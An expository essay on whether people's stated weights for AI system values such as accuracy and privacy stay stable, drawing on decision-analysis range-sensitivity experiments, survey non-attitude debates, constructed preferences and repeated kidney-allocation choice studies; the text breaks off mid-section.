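# Do people's stated value weights for AI systems hold up under balanced information and discussion?

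## What a stated value weight is and what it means for it to be stable

A stated value weight is a number or rank a person gives to show how much one value should count against others in a system. For an AI system, the values might include accuracy, privacy, safety and explanation. Researchers, companies and public bodies ask people for these weights and can use the answers to help write a specification, which states in words or numbers what an AI system should aim for and how it should settle conflicts between its aims.

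Suppose a user filling in a questionnaire about an AI assistant rates accuracy above privacy. She hasn't been told how much accuracy the assistant would lose if it stopped storing her conversations, or what happens to the conversations it stores. Her answer is an importance rating, a weight for a value in general, given without seeing how much of each value she would get or give up. Suppose she then learns that storing everything raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, and she now puts privacy first. Her values may have changed, or they may be the same and she has only learned what the options were. To tell these cases apart, we need a definite account of what a weight measures.

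### The additive model

Decision analysis, the field that helps people choose between options when their aims conflict, has a standard account. Score each option on each value from 0, for the worst level on offer, to 100, for the best. The overall value of an option $a$ is then the sum of each weight times the option's score on that value:

$$V(a) = w_1 v_1(a) + w_2 v_2(a) + \dots + w_n v_n(a)$$

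Here $v_j(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on value $j$, $w_j$ is the weight of that value, and the weights add up to 1. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) uses this form. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, explains the weights as exchange rates. A score of 70 on accuracy and a score of 70 on privacy are like sums in two currencies, which the weights convert. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, similarly describes a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for achieving less on another.

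The sum makes sense only if the values do not interact. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who wants a park and a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the pool once there is a park, so no fixed weight for the pool describes her preferences. An AI user could easily be in the same position, wanting explanations badly from a system that often errs but hardly at all from one that seldom does. The Government Analysis Function tells analysts to listen for people who hesitate and answer "it depends", since this is how the problem usually appears. Such a person's weights will change whenever the other values change, and an observer who assumes the additive model will mistake this for inconsistency.

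### Why a weight needs a range

The scores run from the worst level to the best, so a weight depends on the distance between those levels, called the attribute range. Suppose the available assistants answer between 80% and 90% of factual questions correctly, and their privacy runs from "stores everything" to "stores nothing". Our user gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4. If every percentage point of accuracy matters equally to her, each of the 10 points is worth 0.06.

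Now suppose the most accurate assistant leaves the market, so accuracy runs only from 80% to 85%. Five points at 0.06 each make 0.3, half of what the accuracy range was worth before. Privacy still counts for 0.4. The weights must add up to 1, so dividing each value by their sum, 0.7, gives accuracy a weight of about 0.43 and privacy about 0.57. Privacy now has the larger weight, although she values a point of accuracy, and her privacy, as much as before.

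| Accuracy on offer | Accuracy weight | Privacy weight | Score of the most accurate, least private assistant | Score of the least accurate, most private assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% to 90% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60 | 40 |
| 80% to 85% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 43 | 57 |

Her exchange rate between privacy and accuracy is the same in both rows. Full privacy is worth 0.4 to her and a point of accuracy is worth 0.06, so she would give up at most 6⅔ points of accuracy for full privacy. She declines when privacy means losing ten points and accepts when it means losing five.

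In the reverse case, which is less obvious and probably more common, the weights stay the same but the trade-off they imply changes. Suppose that after the market narrows she still answers 0.6 and 0.4. A point of accuracy is now worth 0.12, so her answer, taken literally, means that she would give up only 3⅓ points of accuracy for full privacy instead of 6⅔. Normatively, a wider range should bring a larger weight, other things being equal, but the experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* found that direct importance ratings did not follow this principle.

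The halving is exact only if every point of accuracy matters equally. Often the early gains matter more. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of an emergency service, where going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. If the step from 80% to 85% accounted for 70% of the value of the whole accuracy range for our user, accuracy would have a weight of 0.42 and still rank slightly above privacy at 0.4.

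### Importance ratings and swing weights

Decision analysts address this by asking about the range directly. A swing weight measures how much a person cares about moving one value from its worst level to its best, compared with the same move in the other values. Morton demonstrates the method with a choice of house. The buyer imagines owning a house that is the worst on every count. It costs £220,000, lies in the outermost zone, has no character and measures 500 square feet. She ranks the improvements she could make by raising one feature at a time to the best level available, then rates each improvement as a fraction of her favourite. The £100,000 price cut is her favourite and gets 1.00, the move to the centre gets 0.85, the extra 200 square feet 0.50, and character 0.30.

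A second method checks the fractions. The buyer compares a small house at £120,000 with a large one at £220,000, and the price of the small one is raised until she no longer cares which she gets. If that happens at £180,000, and if £180,000 sits halfway down her scale of value for money, then the extra space is worth half of the full price cut to her. For the assistant, the user would be asked how far the accuracy of the data-storing version would have to fall before she was indifferent between it and the private version at 80%. With the weights above, her answer should be about 86.7%.

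An importance rating involves none of this. The Government Analysis Function calls weighting by the names of the criteria "not a valid approach". In its example, safety may get a very high weight because it sounds important, even when the best and worst options hardly differ on it. Morton goes further and describes questions about the relative importance of criteria as meaningless, although people can answer them. The question "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no meaningful answer until someone specifies how much money and how many lives.

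Calling such a rating meaningless seems a little strong. Someone who rates privacy in an AI system probably imagines some good and bad cases, and her rating may be sensible for those. But nobody else knows which cases she imagined, and she may imagine different ones next time.

### Four ways to test stability

To call a weight stable is to say that it stays the same when something else changes. There are four things a researcher might change:

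- Time. Ask the same question later, with nothing new supplied. How far a person gives the same answer is the retest stability.
- Method. Ask about the same values in another way, for instance by swing weighting, or by estimating a revealed weight from the person's choices or ratings of concrete options.
- Information. Ask again after people have received balanced information, which is material that gives the main arguments and facts on each side and that people who disagree have checked. Stability under information is how far answers then stay the same, beyond what retesting alone would change.
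- Discussion. Ask again after people have talked the question over with others.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the failures mean different things. If the answer changes when only time has passed, the cause may be carelessness, a vague question, an event in between, or the lack of any real opinion. If it changes with the method, at least one of the methods is affecting the answer. A change after information is harder to interpret. As the worked example showed, a user who learns that accuracy differs by five points rather than ten should change her normalised weight to stay consistent. Her values have changed only if her exchange rate has changed too. A study meant to detect changed values therefore has to use the same range in both surveys or ask for the trade-off directly.

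In a discussion, participants may hear a reason they had never considered, or they may defer to whoever talks most confidently. In practice, the two best-known formats combine discussion with information.

A Deliberative Poll starts with a survey of a representative sample. The participants then read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator and question experts. Afterwards they answer the survey again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers.

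A citizens' jury is much smaller. The organisers recruit a group that matches the population demographically. The jurors hear witnesses over several days, then vote on a set question. To measure how their views changed, the organisers also need to hold a vote at the start.

Neither format alone can separate the effect of the briefing from the effect of the discussion. That would require a comparison group that reads the same material but doesn't discuss it.

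### Net change, gross change and noise

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 put accuracy first and 50 put privacy first. After a briefing, 30 people switch from accuracy to privacy and 30 switch from privacy to accuracy, so the split is still 50 to 50. Net change, the shift in the group's average or share, is zero, but gross change, the share of individuals who moved in any direction, is 60%. A report that gave only the two group totals would make the group look perfectly stable, even though most people had changed their answer. Net change can never exceed gross change, but gross change can be large even when net change is small.

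Gross change has a weakness of its own, which is that it counts mistakes. People misread questions, tick the wrong box or answer in a passing mood. Suppose everyone has a fixed view on a two-way question, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the other. A person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

So 18% of people will seem to have switched between two surveys even though nobody has changed their mind. On these assumptions, 18% gross change after a briefing is no evidence that the briefing changed anyone's mind.

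Noise also hides some real changes, so subtracting 18 points from the observed share is a reasonable first step but gives too low an estimate. Someone who changed their mind will seem not to have if exactly one of their answers is wrong, which again happens 18% of the time. If a share $c$ of people really changed, the share whose answers differ is $0.82c + 0.18(1-c)$, or $0.18 + 0.64c$. An observed 30% then implies that about 19% really changed, while subtraction gives 12%.

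Noise can also produce net change when its level shifts. Suppose 80% of people truly put accuracy first. If each person has a 10% chance of answering wrongly, the survey will show 74%, because more people answer wrongly in the large group than in the small one. If the briefing makes the question clearer and the error rate falls to 5%, the second survey will show 77%, a three-point gain for accuracy even though nobody changed their mind.

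Nobody knows the error rate in advance, so a study needs a retest baseline. A control group can provide one by answering the same questions over the same interval without receiving any information. Without that baseline, two surveys show little about whether attitudes changed, because, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out, it is impossible to tell systematic attitude change from random fluctuation with only two points in time.

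### Non-attitudes and vague questions

The error model assumes that everyone has a real underlying view. The political scientist Philip Converse denied this in 1964, citing a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if they had answered by flipping a coin. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the 1958 answers would have been better predictors.

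Converse proposed that some people hold a firm opinion and repeat it every time they are asked, while everyone else has no opinion and answers more or less at random because an interviewer has asked. He later called such responses non-attitudes. This model fitted almost perfectly for a question on the roles of government and private enterprise in housing and electric power, on which he estimated that under a fifth of the electorate had genuine views. It fitted other questions less well. He concluded, in a passage Zaller and Feldman quote, that large parts of an electorate "simply do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that political elites have fought over for years.

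Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, gave the main reply. He built a model of survey answers that allowed for vague questions and response categories, estimated how much error this vagueness introduced, and applied the estimates to Converse's data. He found that nearly all the inconsistency came from the questions rather than the respondents. Achen also noted that Converse had to revise the questions before putting them to congressmen, who found the simplistic wording hard to answer.

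The dispute is hard to settle because the two accounts predict such similar figures. Agreement of thirteen in twenty, or 65%, between two surveys would arise if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% flipped coins. It would also arise if everyone had a fixed opinion but each answer was wrong about 23% of the time. A third survey does not help if the public is evenly divided, since on either account a little under half the people would give the same answer all three times.

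Looking at who gives inconsistent answers can help distinguish the two accounts. If non-attitudes are the cause, instability should be concentrated among people with little interest in the subject. Converse found that respondents who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave substantially steadier answers on it. Achen found only slight differences across the population in how well people understood the questions. Each result favours its author's account, and both processes are probably at work.

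If Achen is right, better questions will uncover people's stable weights for AI systems, but if Converse is right, many people have no weight to uncover until they have learned something about the subject. A bare importance rating faces both problems, because few people have had reason to form a view on how much explanation an automated decision should come with, and a question that gives no range is very vague. The Government Analysis Function warns that when criteria have no defined levels, people may interpret the range differently. The same person may also interpret it differently on different days. The Function adds that direct ratings of how strongly people prefer something have limited repeatability, while simple rankings tend to repeat well. Part of the instability in numerical weights may therefore come from asking for a number.

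### Constructed preferences

Psychologists found a third possibility by varying how they asked people about their preferences instead of when. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviewed some 25 years of experiments and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, rather than simply reporting ones they already have. People form these constructed preferences from whatever the question makes salient.

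Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, which means that two equivalent ways of asking will give the same order of preference. In one experiment on this assumption, gamblers on the floor of a Las Vegas casino saw two bets. The safer one gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people focus more on the amounts of money when they set a price, and more on the chances of winning when they choose.

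An experiment on road safety comes closer to value weights. It compared two programmes, one that saved more lives and one that cost less per life saved. When people simply chose between them, 67% took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers showed which programme each person would have taken at the original figures, and only 4% favoured the one that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues explain the gap by saying that people who must choose look for a good reason, such as one option being better on the most important attribute, while people who must find a matching number have to think about amounts.

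The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran a study designed to discredit these reversals, but the reversals persisted even with real incentives and controls for thirteen objections. Later experimenters did eliminate them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so people who construct their preferences as they answer can still learn to be consistent. But someone filling in a survey about an AI system gets no feedback and faces no penalty, and Slovic expects people to construct their preferences especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

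People with non-attitudes answer at random, so their answers scatter in both directions and partly cancel out in a group total. Constructed preferences shift in the direction the question favors, as when the road-safety totals moved by 63 percentage points. Random answers also fail a retest, whereas constructed ones may pass it easily, because the same wording on a later day brings the same considerations to mind. If a user rates accuracy at 9 and privacy at 6 in both March and September, she has shown that the question affects her consistently. She might still accept the less accurate assistant the first time someone offers her a choice between two real ones, and we can't decide from any measure of stability whether her ratings or her choice should count.

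## How importance ratings respond to ranges, question format and reasons

When the available options change but a person's values do not, the additive model determines how much her weights should change. This gives researchers a right answer to test the weights against, which is rare in studies of preferences. They ask for weights, widen or narrow the range of one attribute, ask again, and compare the new weights with those implied by the first answers.

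### What people do when a range changes

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, tested this with 24 psychology undergraduates at the University of Southern California. The students learned a procedure called SMART, in which the least important attribute gets 10 points and every other attribute gets a multiple of that. They applied it to five apartments and to five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, with six attributes for each. They then repeated both problems with one range changed. For instance, break-ins near the apartments ran from 0 to 20 a year in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The students rescored that attribute and reweighted all six. The researchers had instructed them to take ranges into account.

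Four students could not follow the procedure, which left 20 students and 40 reweightings. In 19 of these the weight moved in the right direction, in 16 it moved in the wrong direction, and in 5 it did not change. Most of the moves in the right direction were too small, and only one of the 40 answers was correct. But the required changes were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so a little carelessness the second time could have obscured them.

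The second experiment therefore made the change in range obvious, using three cars and two attributes, gas mileage and the weight of the car. The students learned that the experimenter considered mileage, which ran from 10 to 30 miles per gallon, twice as important as the car's weight. They then had to suppose that every car's mileage had doubled, so that it ran from 20 to 60. Because the range has doubled, the ratio should go from 2:1 to 4:1, and the weight on mileage from 0.67 to 0.8. Of the 34 students who got this version, 24 said that nothing should change, and five gave exactly the right answer. Another 35 students were also told that the experimenter felt the same as before about any specific mileage, so the weights had to change. Only 7 of them raised the weight on mileage, and twice as many lowered it.

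Some of those who lowered the weight may have been thinking about fuel use. Over 100 miles, a car that does 10 miles per gallon burns 6⅔ gallons more than one that does 30, while a car that does 20 burns only 3⅓ gallons more than one that does 60. Doubling every car's mileage therefore halves the difference in fuel use between the best car and the worst, so a driver who cares about the fuel bill should give mileage less weight. The experimenter's scores ruled this reading out because they gave the same credit for every extra mile per gallon, but it is a natural way to think about mileage, so even a question with an explicit range can leave people unsure what the units are worth.

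Later researchers measured how far people fall short. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), tested two methods and found that people adjusted too little with both. The shortfall was smaller for a regression procedure, which estimates weights statistically from judgements of whole options, than for direct ratios of importance. They also devised a range sensitivity index, which Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, sets out. Write each weight $w$ as a ratio to all the other weights together, $r = w/(1-w)$, so that 0.6 becomes 1.5. The index is the change a person makes in this ratio, divided by the change she should make:

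$$\text{RSI} = \frac{r_{\text{given}} - r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{required}} - r_{\text{old}}}$$

An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means exactly the right one. Monat's table puts von Nitzsch and Weber's results between 0.17 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, or about a third of the required change. (His text elsewhere says about half.)

In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer compared direct importance ratings with swing weights and with trade-off questions, in which people say how much of one attribute would make up for a loss on another. Monat gives the index for each method. The user from the previous section should lower her weight on accuracy from 0.60 to 0.43 when the accuracy on offer shrinks from ten points to five. The table shows the weight she would give if she adjusted as much as Fischer's participants did, and how many points of accuracy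 that weight implies she would give up for full privacy.

| Method | Range sensitivity index | Accuracy weight after the range narrows | Points of accuracy she would seem willing to give up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adjustment | 0 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.59 | 3.5 |
| Swing weight | 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.8 |
| Trade-off question | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.51 to 0.48 | 4.9 to 5.5 |
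| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.43 | 6.7 |

Swing weighting removes much of the error, but it still puts accuracy slightly ahead of privacy when privacy should lead. Direct ratings remove almost none of the error. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights were more sensitive to range than direct ratios. Fischer's explanation is that people notice the range more when a question makes them compare a gain on one attribute with a gain on another, which a direct rating does not require.

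Trade-off questions have their own bias. In Fischer's experiments, they produced a higher weight for the most important attribute than swing weighting or direct ratings did. A researcher who switches to trade-off questions to address the range problem may therefore also shift weight towards whichever value people already put first.

### Why the weights stay put

One explanation is that people already have a range in mind. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested that someone rating the importance of mileage thinks of the cars she might plausibly come across, and sees no reason to change her answer when an experimenter shows her an unusual set of three. Experiments by Beattie and Baron (1991), which Monat describes, fit this quite well. Five of the six found no sensitivity to range. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants could not relate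 to anything they knew, so the only range they had was the one in the experiment. But Monat also cites Yeung and Soman (2005), who found that people responded more to an attribute's range when the attribute was easy to evaluate. It isn't obvious how to reconcile the two sets of findings.

Monat adds a social reason. Suppose every design for a bridge far exceeds the safety standard. A decision analyst would give safety a small weight because the remaining differences in safety hardly matter. But the person responsible for the bridge still considers safety vital, and giving it a small weight looks like admitting otherwise. Monat thinks people resist giving such weights because they don't want to seem to hold values that vary with the situation. He says this is speculation, but this reluctance seems likely to matter a lot for values such as safety and fairness, and less for trunk space.

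His remedy is to keep the importance ratings and change the scale. Each person names the best and worst levels she knows of or can imagine, and the analyst scores the options between those levels rather than between the best and worst on offer. Monat tried this on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using three family cars priced within $200 of each other at around $23,000. The Cavalier cost $100 less than the Saturn, got one mile per gallon less and scored one point lower on style. The Saturn ranked above the Cavalier for everyone when Monat used importance ratings with personal scales, but the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six people when he used swing weights.

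Monat counts those six as errors, which is hard to accept, because preferring $100 to a slightly better-looking car is not a mistake. He also chose cases in which swing weights were likely to do badly, since a heavily weighted attribute barely differed between the options. Still, where the two methods disagreed about the cars, the median swing weight on price was 0.33 and the median importance weight was 0.36, even though the swing weight was for a difference of $200 and the importance weight was for a personal scale with a median width of $10,000. These people seem to have answered the swing question as if it were the importance question.

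The experiment also shows that people can have very different cases in mind when they rate importance. When asked for a very poor price for a family sedan, people named figures from $22,000 to $60,000. For an excellent price, they named figures from $10,000 to $22,000. In two further experiments, Monat asked people how they had arrived at their extremes. Of the 30 people unfamiliar with the product, 21 had imagined their extremes, compared with 3 of the 26 who knew it quite well.

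Von Nitzsch and Weber had tried something similar, and their weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than the others. Monat replies that they never asked people to state the extremes. That seems a fair point, and it is easy to act on. Researchers who ask how important privacy is could also ask respondents to describe the best and worst cases they have in mind.

### Splitting a value into parts

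How finely a list divides its objectives can change the weights even when the options and their ranges stay the same. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, divided three objectives into three, four, five or six attributes and had people weight them. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several weighting methods, though somewhat less with those that derive weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think the added detail makes an objective more salient and easier to bring to mind.

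Suppose a questionnaire about an AI system lists privacy once but divides fairness into three items: equal error rates for different groups, equal access, and a fair way to appeal. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start by giving every item the same weight, then adjust towards what they actually prefer, but stop too soon.

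Suppose a user would give privacy 0.6 and fairness 0.4 if she adjusted fully from equal weights, but she always adjusts only halfway. On a list with just two items, she starts from 0.5 each and ends with privacy at 0.55. On the longer list, which has one privacy item and three fairness items, she starts from 0.25 each, so fairness starts at 0.75 in total. Adjusting halfway leaves privacy at 0.425 and fairness at 0.575, so the two extra items make fairness her first priority.

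A survey can ask about privacy and fairness first, and only then divide up the weight on fairness, so that the number of headings can't affect fairness's total. But a respondent then starts from an even split between the two, however much fairness covers. If its three parts are separate concerns, each about as serious as privacy, an even split gives fairness too little weight. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also mention earlier experiments suggesting that an attribute gets more weight when it stands higher in the hierarchy. It's hard to think of a neutral layout, but a survey can at least give the two versions to different halves of the sample and report the difference in weights.

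Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen object that earlier evidence for the splitting effect comes from weights averaged over large groups. They argue that such averages tend towards even weights and do not describe any individual. They are right on this point, because an average shows only the net change. *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* reports an experiment in which splitting moved weights in both directions. It suggests that people's answers mainly reflect how they rank the items, and only partly how strongly they prefer one to another.

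A made-up scoring rule shows how ranking could do this. Suppose the item a user ranks last gets one point, the next gets two, and so on, and each item's weight is its share of the total. If she ranks privacy above fairness, fairness gets 1 point of 3, a weight of 0.33. If fairness is then split into three items and she still ranks privacy first, those three items get 6 points of 10, so the weight of fairness rises to 0.6. Another user might sensibly rank fairness as a whole above privacy but each of its parts below privacy. For her, the same split lowers the weight of fairness from 0.67 to 0.6.

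The individual pattern may not matter much to someone who needs only the group's average, which is biased either way. But it matters a good deal for correcting the bias, because applying the same correction to every respondent would make some ratings worse.

### Asking people for their reasons

In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested whether values hold up when people think about them. They hypothesised that values are cultural truisms, meaning beliefs that are widely shared and rarely questioned. Maio notes in his 2002 lecture article, *Values*, that people use values such as freedom and equality as premises in debates. For example, one person opposes abortion because it threatens the sanctity of life, and another favours it because it promotes freedom. People who use a value only as a premise get little practice defending it, and may feel strongly about it but have few arguments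 for it.

In the first experiment, participants analysed their reasons for particular values. Maio and Olson predicted that this would change the values, and it did. If people already had good reasons for their values, reviewing those reasons should have left the values unchanged.

The second experiment tested this explanation directly by giving some participants reasons that supported their values. Analysing reasons then changed the values only of participants who had not been given any. This supports Maio and Olson's account, although the participants whose values held steady had been given reasons rather than working them out for themselves beforehand. People who had worked out their own reasons should also hold steady if the account is right, but supplied reasons might work differently. A participant who has just read several arguments for equality has been given some encouragement to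 keep rating it highly, as well as reasons to draw on.

Unlike this kind of support, balanced information includes reasons for giving a value less weight, so the second experiment doesn't show that a briefing with both sides would keep people's weights steady. But it suggests that some of the change after a briefing could come from asking people to think about their reasons, whatever facts the briefing contains.

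The third experiment gives some reason to doubt that people's value ratings are better after they have thought about them. Maio and Olson checked how well the ratings predicted people's attitudes on relevant issues. After participants had analysed their reasons, the ratings predicted attitudes less well than before, but only among high self-monitors, people who tend to adapt their behaviour to the situation. The effect of analysing reasons on the values themselves held across a range of individual differences. The weaker prediction may mean that reflection made the ratings less genuine. But the attitudes may have been as unexamined as the original ratings, in which case agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the original ratings were better.

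A truism can easily get the same rating on a retest, unlike the non-attitudes that Converse described. A person who has always rated honesty highly may well keep doing so until somebody asks her why. A survey that asks people to explain their answers could therefore get different weights from one that doesn't, and the researcher couldn't tell from one survey alone.

### Weights over time in wastewater planning

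Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, worked with stakeholder groups on a real decision about water infrastructure in Switzerland, rather than with laboratory students who would not have to live with the outcome. They collected weights repeatedly through online surveys and interviews, using swing weighting and a variant that combines it with SMART, and compared the results with earlier stakeholder interviews.

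The weights changed over time with both methods, but they were more stable with plain swing weighting, which people found slightly more difficult. The difference in weights between the two methods was also statistically significant. But in every procedure, people gave more weight to protecting the environment and having a system that worked well than to reducing costs.

That order is reassuring about retest stability, but less reassuring about whether the weights mean what they should. Someone who always puts the environment above cost, regardless of the size of the environmental gain or the bill, would give a perfectly stable order and have a range sensitivity index of zero.

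Lienert and colleagues also tested whether the differences affected the decision. They ranked six alternatives with each set of weights. An unconventional decentralised system came first or second in 92% of cases, compared with the third of cases expected if the rankings had been random. They conclude that repeating the elicitation with several methods and different stakeholder groups can increase confidence that the results reflect people's true opinions.

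### Whether careful elicitation solves the problem

A decision analyst could reasonably say that most of these failures come from poor questions, and that one should ask about swings, follow up with trade-offs, point out any inconsistency and let people revise their answers. *Software to elicit weights for Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, from the Swiss Federal Institute of Aquatic Science and Technology (Eawag), is designed for this. It can take people through swing weighting and then trade-off questions, with a consistency check and a "learning loop".

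The range experiments support the first part of this advice, since an index of 0.62 is far better than 0.12. They give less support to the consistency check, which detects errors only when the two methods err differently. Fischer's swing weights had an index of 0.62 and his least sensitive trade-off weights had an index of 0.63. In the assistant example, both methods would put accuracy at 0.51 when it should be 0.43, so the answers would agree almost perfectly and pass the check.

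A better check would show the user what her weights imply. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 mean that she would give up to 4.8 points of accuracy for full privacy, so the interviewer can ask whether she would give up six. If she says yes, the weights are wrong, and her answer can be used to correct them.

Another option when the range changes is to calculate new weights by formula instead of asking people again. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt describe how Otway and Edwards (1977) did this for nuclear waste disposal, where experts had given weights for ranges that were often much wider than those of the actual sites. This avoids the problem of people adjusting their weights too little, but it works only if the experts' first answers reflected the first ranges. If the experts rated importance without considering the ranges, the formula carries that error over to the new weights.

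Careful questions about ranges don't address the splitting effect, because every check on a single list uses the same headings. Detecting the effect requires a second list with different headings. The learning loop prompts people to reconsider, and Maio and Olson's results suggest that this may change their values as well as correct their ratings. That may be desirable, but the procedure would then no longer only measure values.

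The best argument that weights are usable is that bad weights often lead to the same decision as correct ones. In the first Californian experiment, students barely did better than chance at adjusting their weights, yet the best option under their weights differed from the best option under correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. The wastewater result points the same way. Both results depend on the options, though. An option that does well on nearly everything will win under almost any weights, so its win is little evidence that the weights were right.

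Monat constructs a case where the error changes the choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, but the three cars on offer differ by only $200, so the weight should drop to 0.18. If she adjusts with an index of 0.62, as Fischer's participants did with swing weights, she lowers it only to 0.51, and the cheapest car beats a clearly better one by 5.07 to 4.94. The risk is greatest when people care a lot about a value and the options hardly differ on it. Before relying on the weights, an analyst can check for this by recalculating the ranking with each set of weights people gave and seeing whether the winner changes.

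## The same kidney-allocation choices put to the same people again

A group based mainly at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities studied how much people's answers change when they learn nothing new. The group asked people which of two patients should get a kidney when only one is available, a moral choice that some people hope AI can help with.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people to choose between the same pairs of patients in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. One experiment used simple pairs and another used more complicated ones. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with a spread of 14 to 15 points around that average. This wide spread suggests that many people hardly ever changed their answers and a few changed them a lot. People also changed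 their answers more often on pairs they found difficult or took longer to decide.

These experiments had fewer than 50 participants, so Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar but much larger one in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. In each session, which took around 22 minutes, participants made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical patients described by eight features. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers reordered the features and sometimes swapped the patients' sides so that participants would not recognise these pairs.

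The six pairs differed in how much the features conflicted. Here are one of the easiest and one of the hardest:

| Feature | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Hard pair: A | Hard pair: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child dependents | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Years of life gained | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Years on the waiting list | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Weekly work hours after transplant | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
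| Alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Past serious crimes | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Body weight | Morbidly obese | Normal | Normal | Underweight |
| Chance of rejecting the kidney | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

In the easy pair, patient A is ahead only on years of life gained. In the hard pair, each patient is ahead on four features. Two other pairs are in between, with each patient ahead on two features and the remaining four equal.

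### How often people changed their answers

Keswani and colleagues measured response stability separately for each person and each repeated pair:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave her commonest answer}}{\text{times she saw the pair}}$$

Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 0.8 and an instability of 20%. (In the sentence next to their formula, the researchers describe stability as the share of answers that depart from the commonest one, but the range they give, 0.5 to 1, fits only the formula.)

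Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six pairs. It was lowest for the two pairs with the least conflict between features and significantly higher for the other four. The researchers had picked the six from 17 candidates after a pilot with 67 people, so that the pairs would vary widely in how much people agreed with each other. A survey with more hard cases would have a higher average, so 6% to 20% is not the rate for a typical choice between patients.

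An instability of 20% is slightly closer to coin-flipping than to perfect consistency. Instability can't exceed 50%, because a person's most common answer to a pair always accounts for at least half of their answers. With only a few answers, it usually accounts for more than half by chance. Participants in the analysis saw each pair between six and ten times, so a person who flipped a coin every time would have an expected stability of 0.62 to 0.66, or an instability of 34% to 38%.

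The figure also understates how often two surveys would disagree. If everyone split their ten answers eight to two, two answers picked at random from the same person would differ 36% of the time, so a survey and a single retest would disagree for about 36% of people. If instead 60% of people always gave the same answer and 40% split their answers evenly, average instability would still be 20%, but the two surveys would disagree for only about 22% of people. The rate for the least stable kidney pair is probably between 22% and 36%, which is above the 18% that an error rate of one in ten produced in the earlier two-survey example.

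Judgements of chatbot responses seem about as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response much better, because people did not reliably repeat their slight preferences. Ten people is a very small sample, and the scale allowed ties, which the kidney-allocation choices did not.

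Larger datasets can rarely provide a better estimate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the datasets most used to train chatbots on human ratings seldom contain two ratings of the same output by the same person. The paper found some repeats in PRISM, a collection of rated chatbot conversations. One annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. But the analysis started from cases where the ratings differed, so it can't be used to estimate how common such differences are.

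### Why hard choices produce unstable answers

To estimate each person's revealed weights, Keswani and colleagues used a model in which the chance of choosing patient A depends on a weighted sum of the differences between the patients:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \beta_1 (A_1 - B_1) + \dots + \beta_8 (A_8 - B_8)$$

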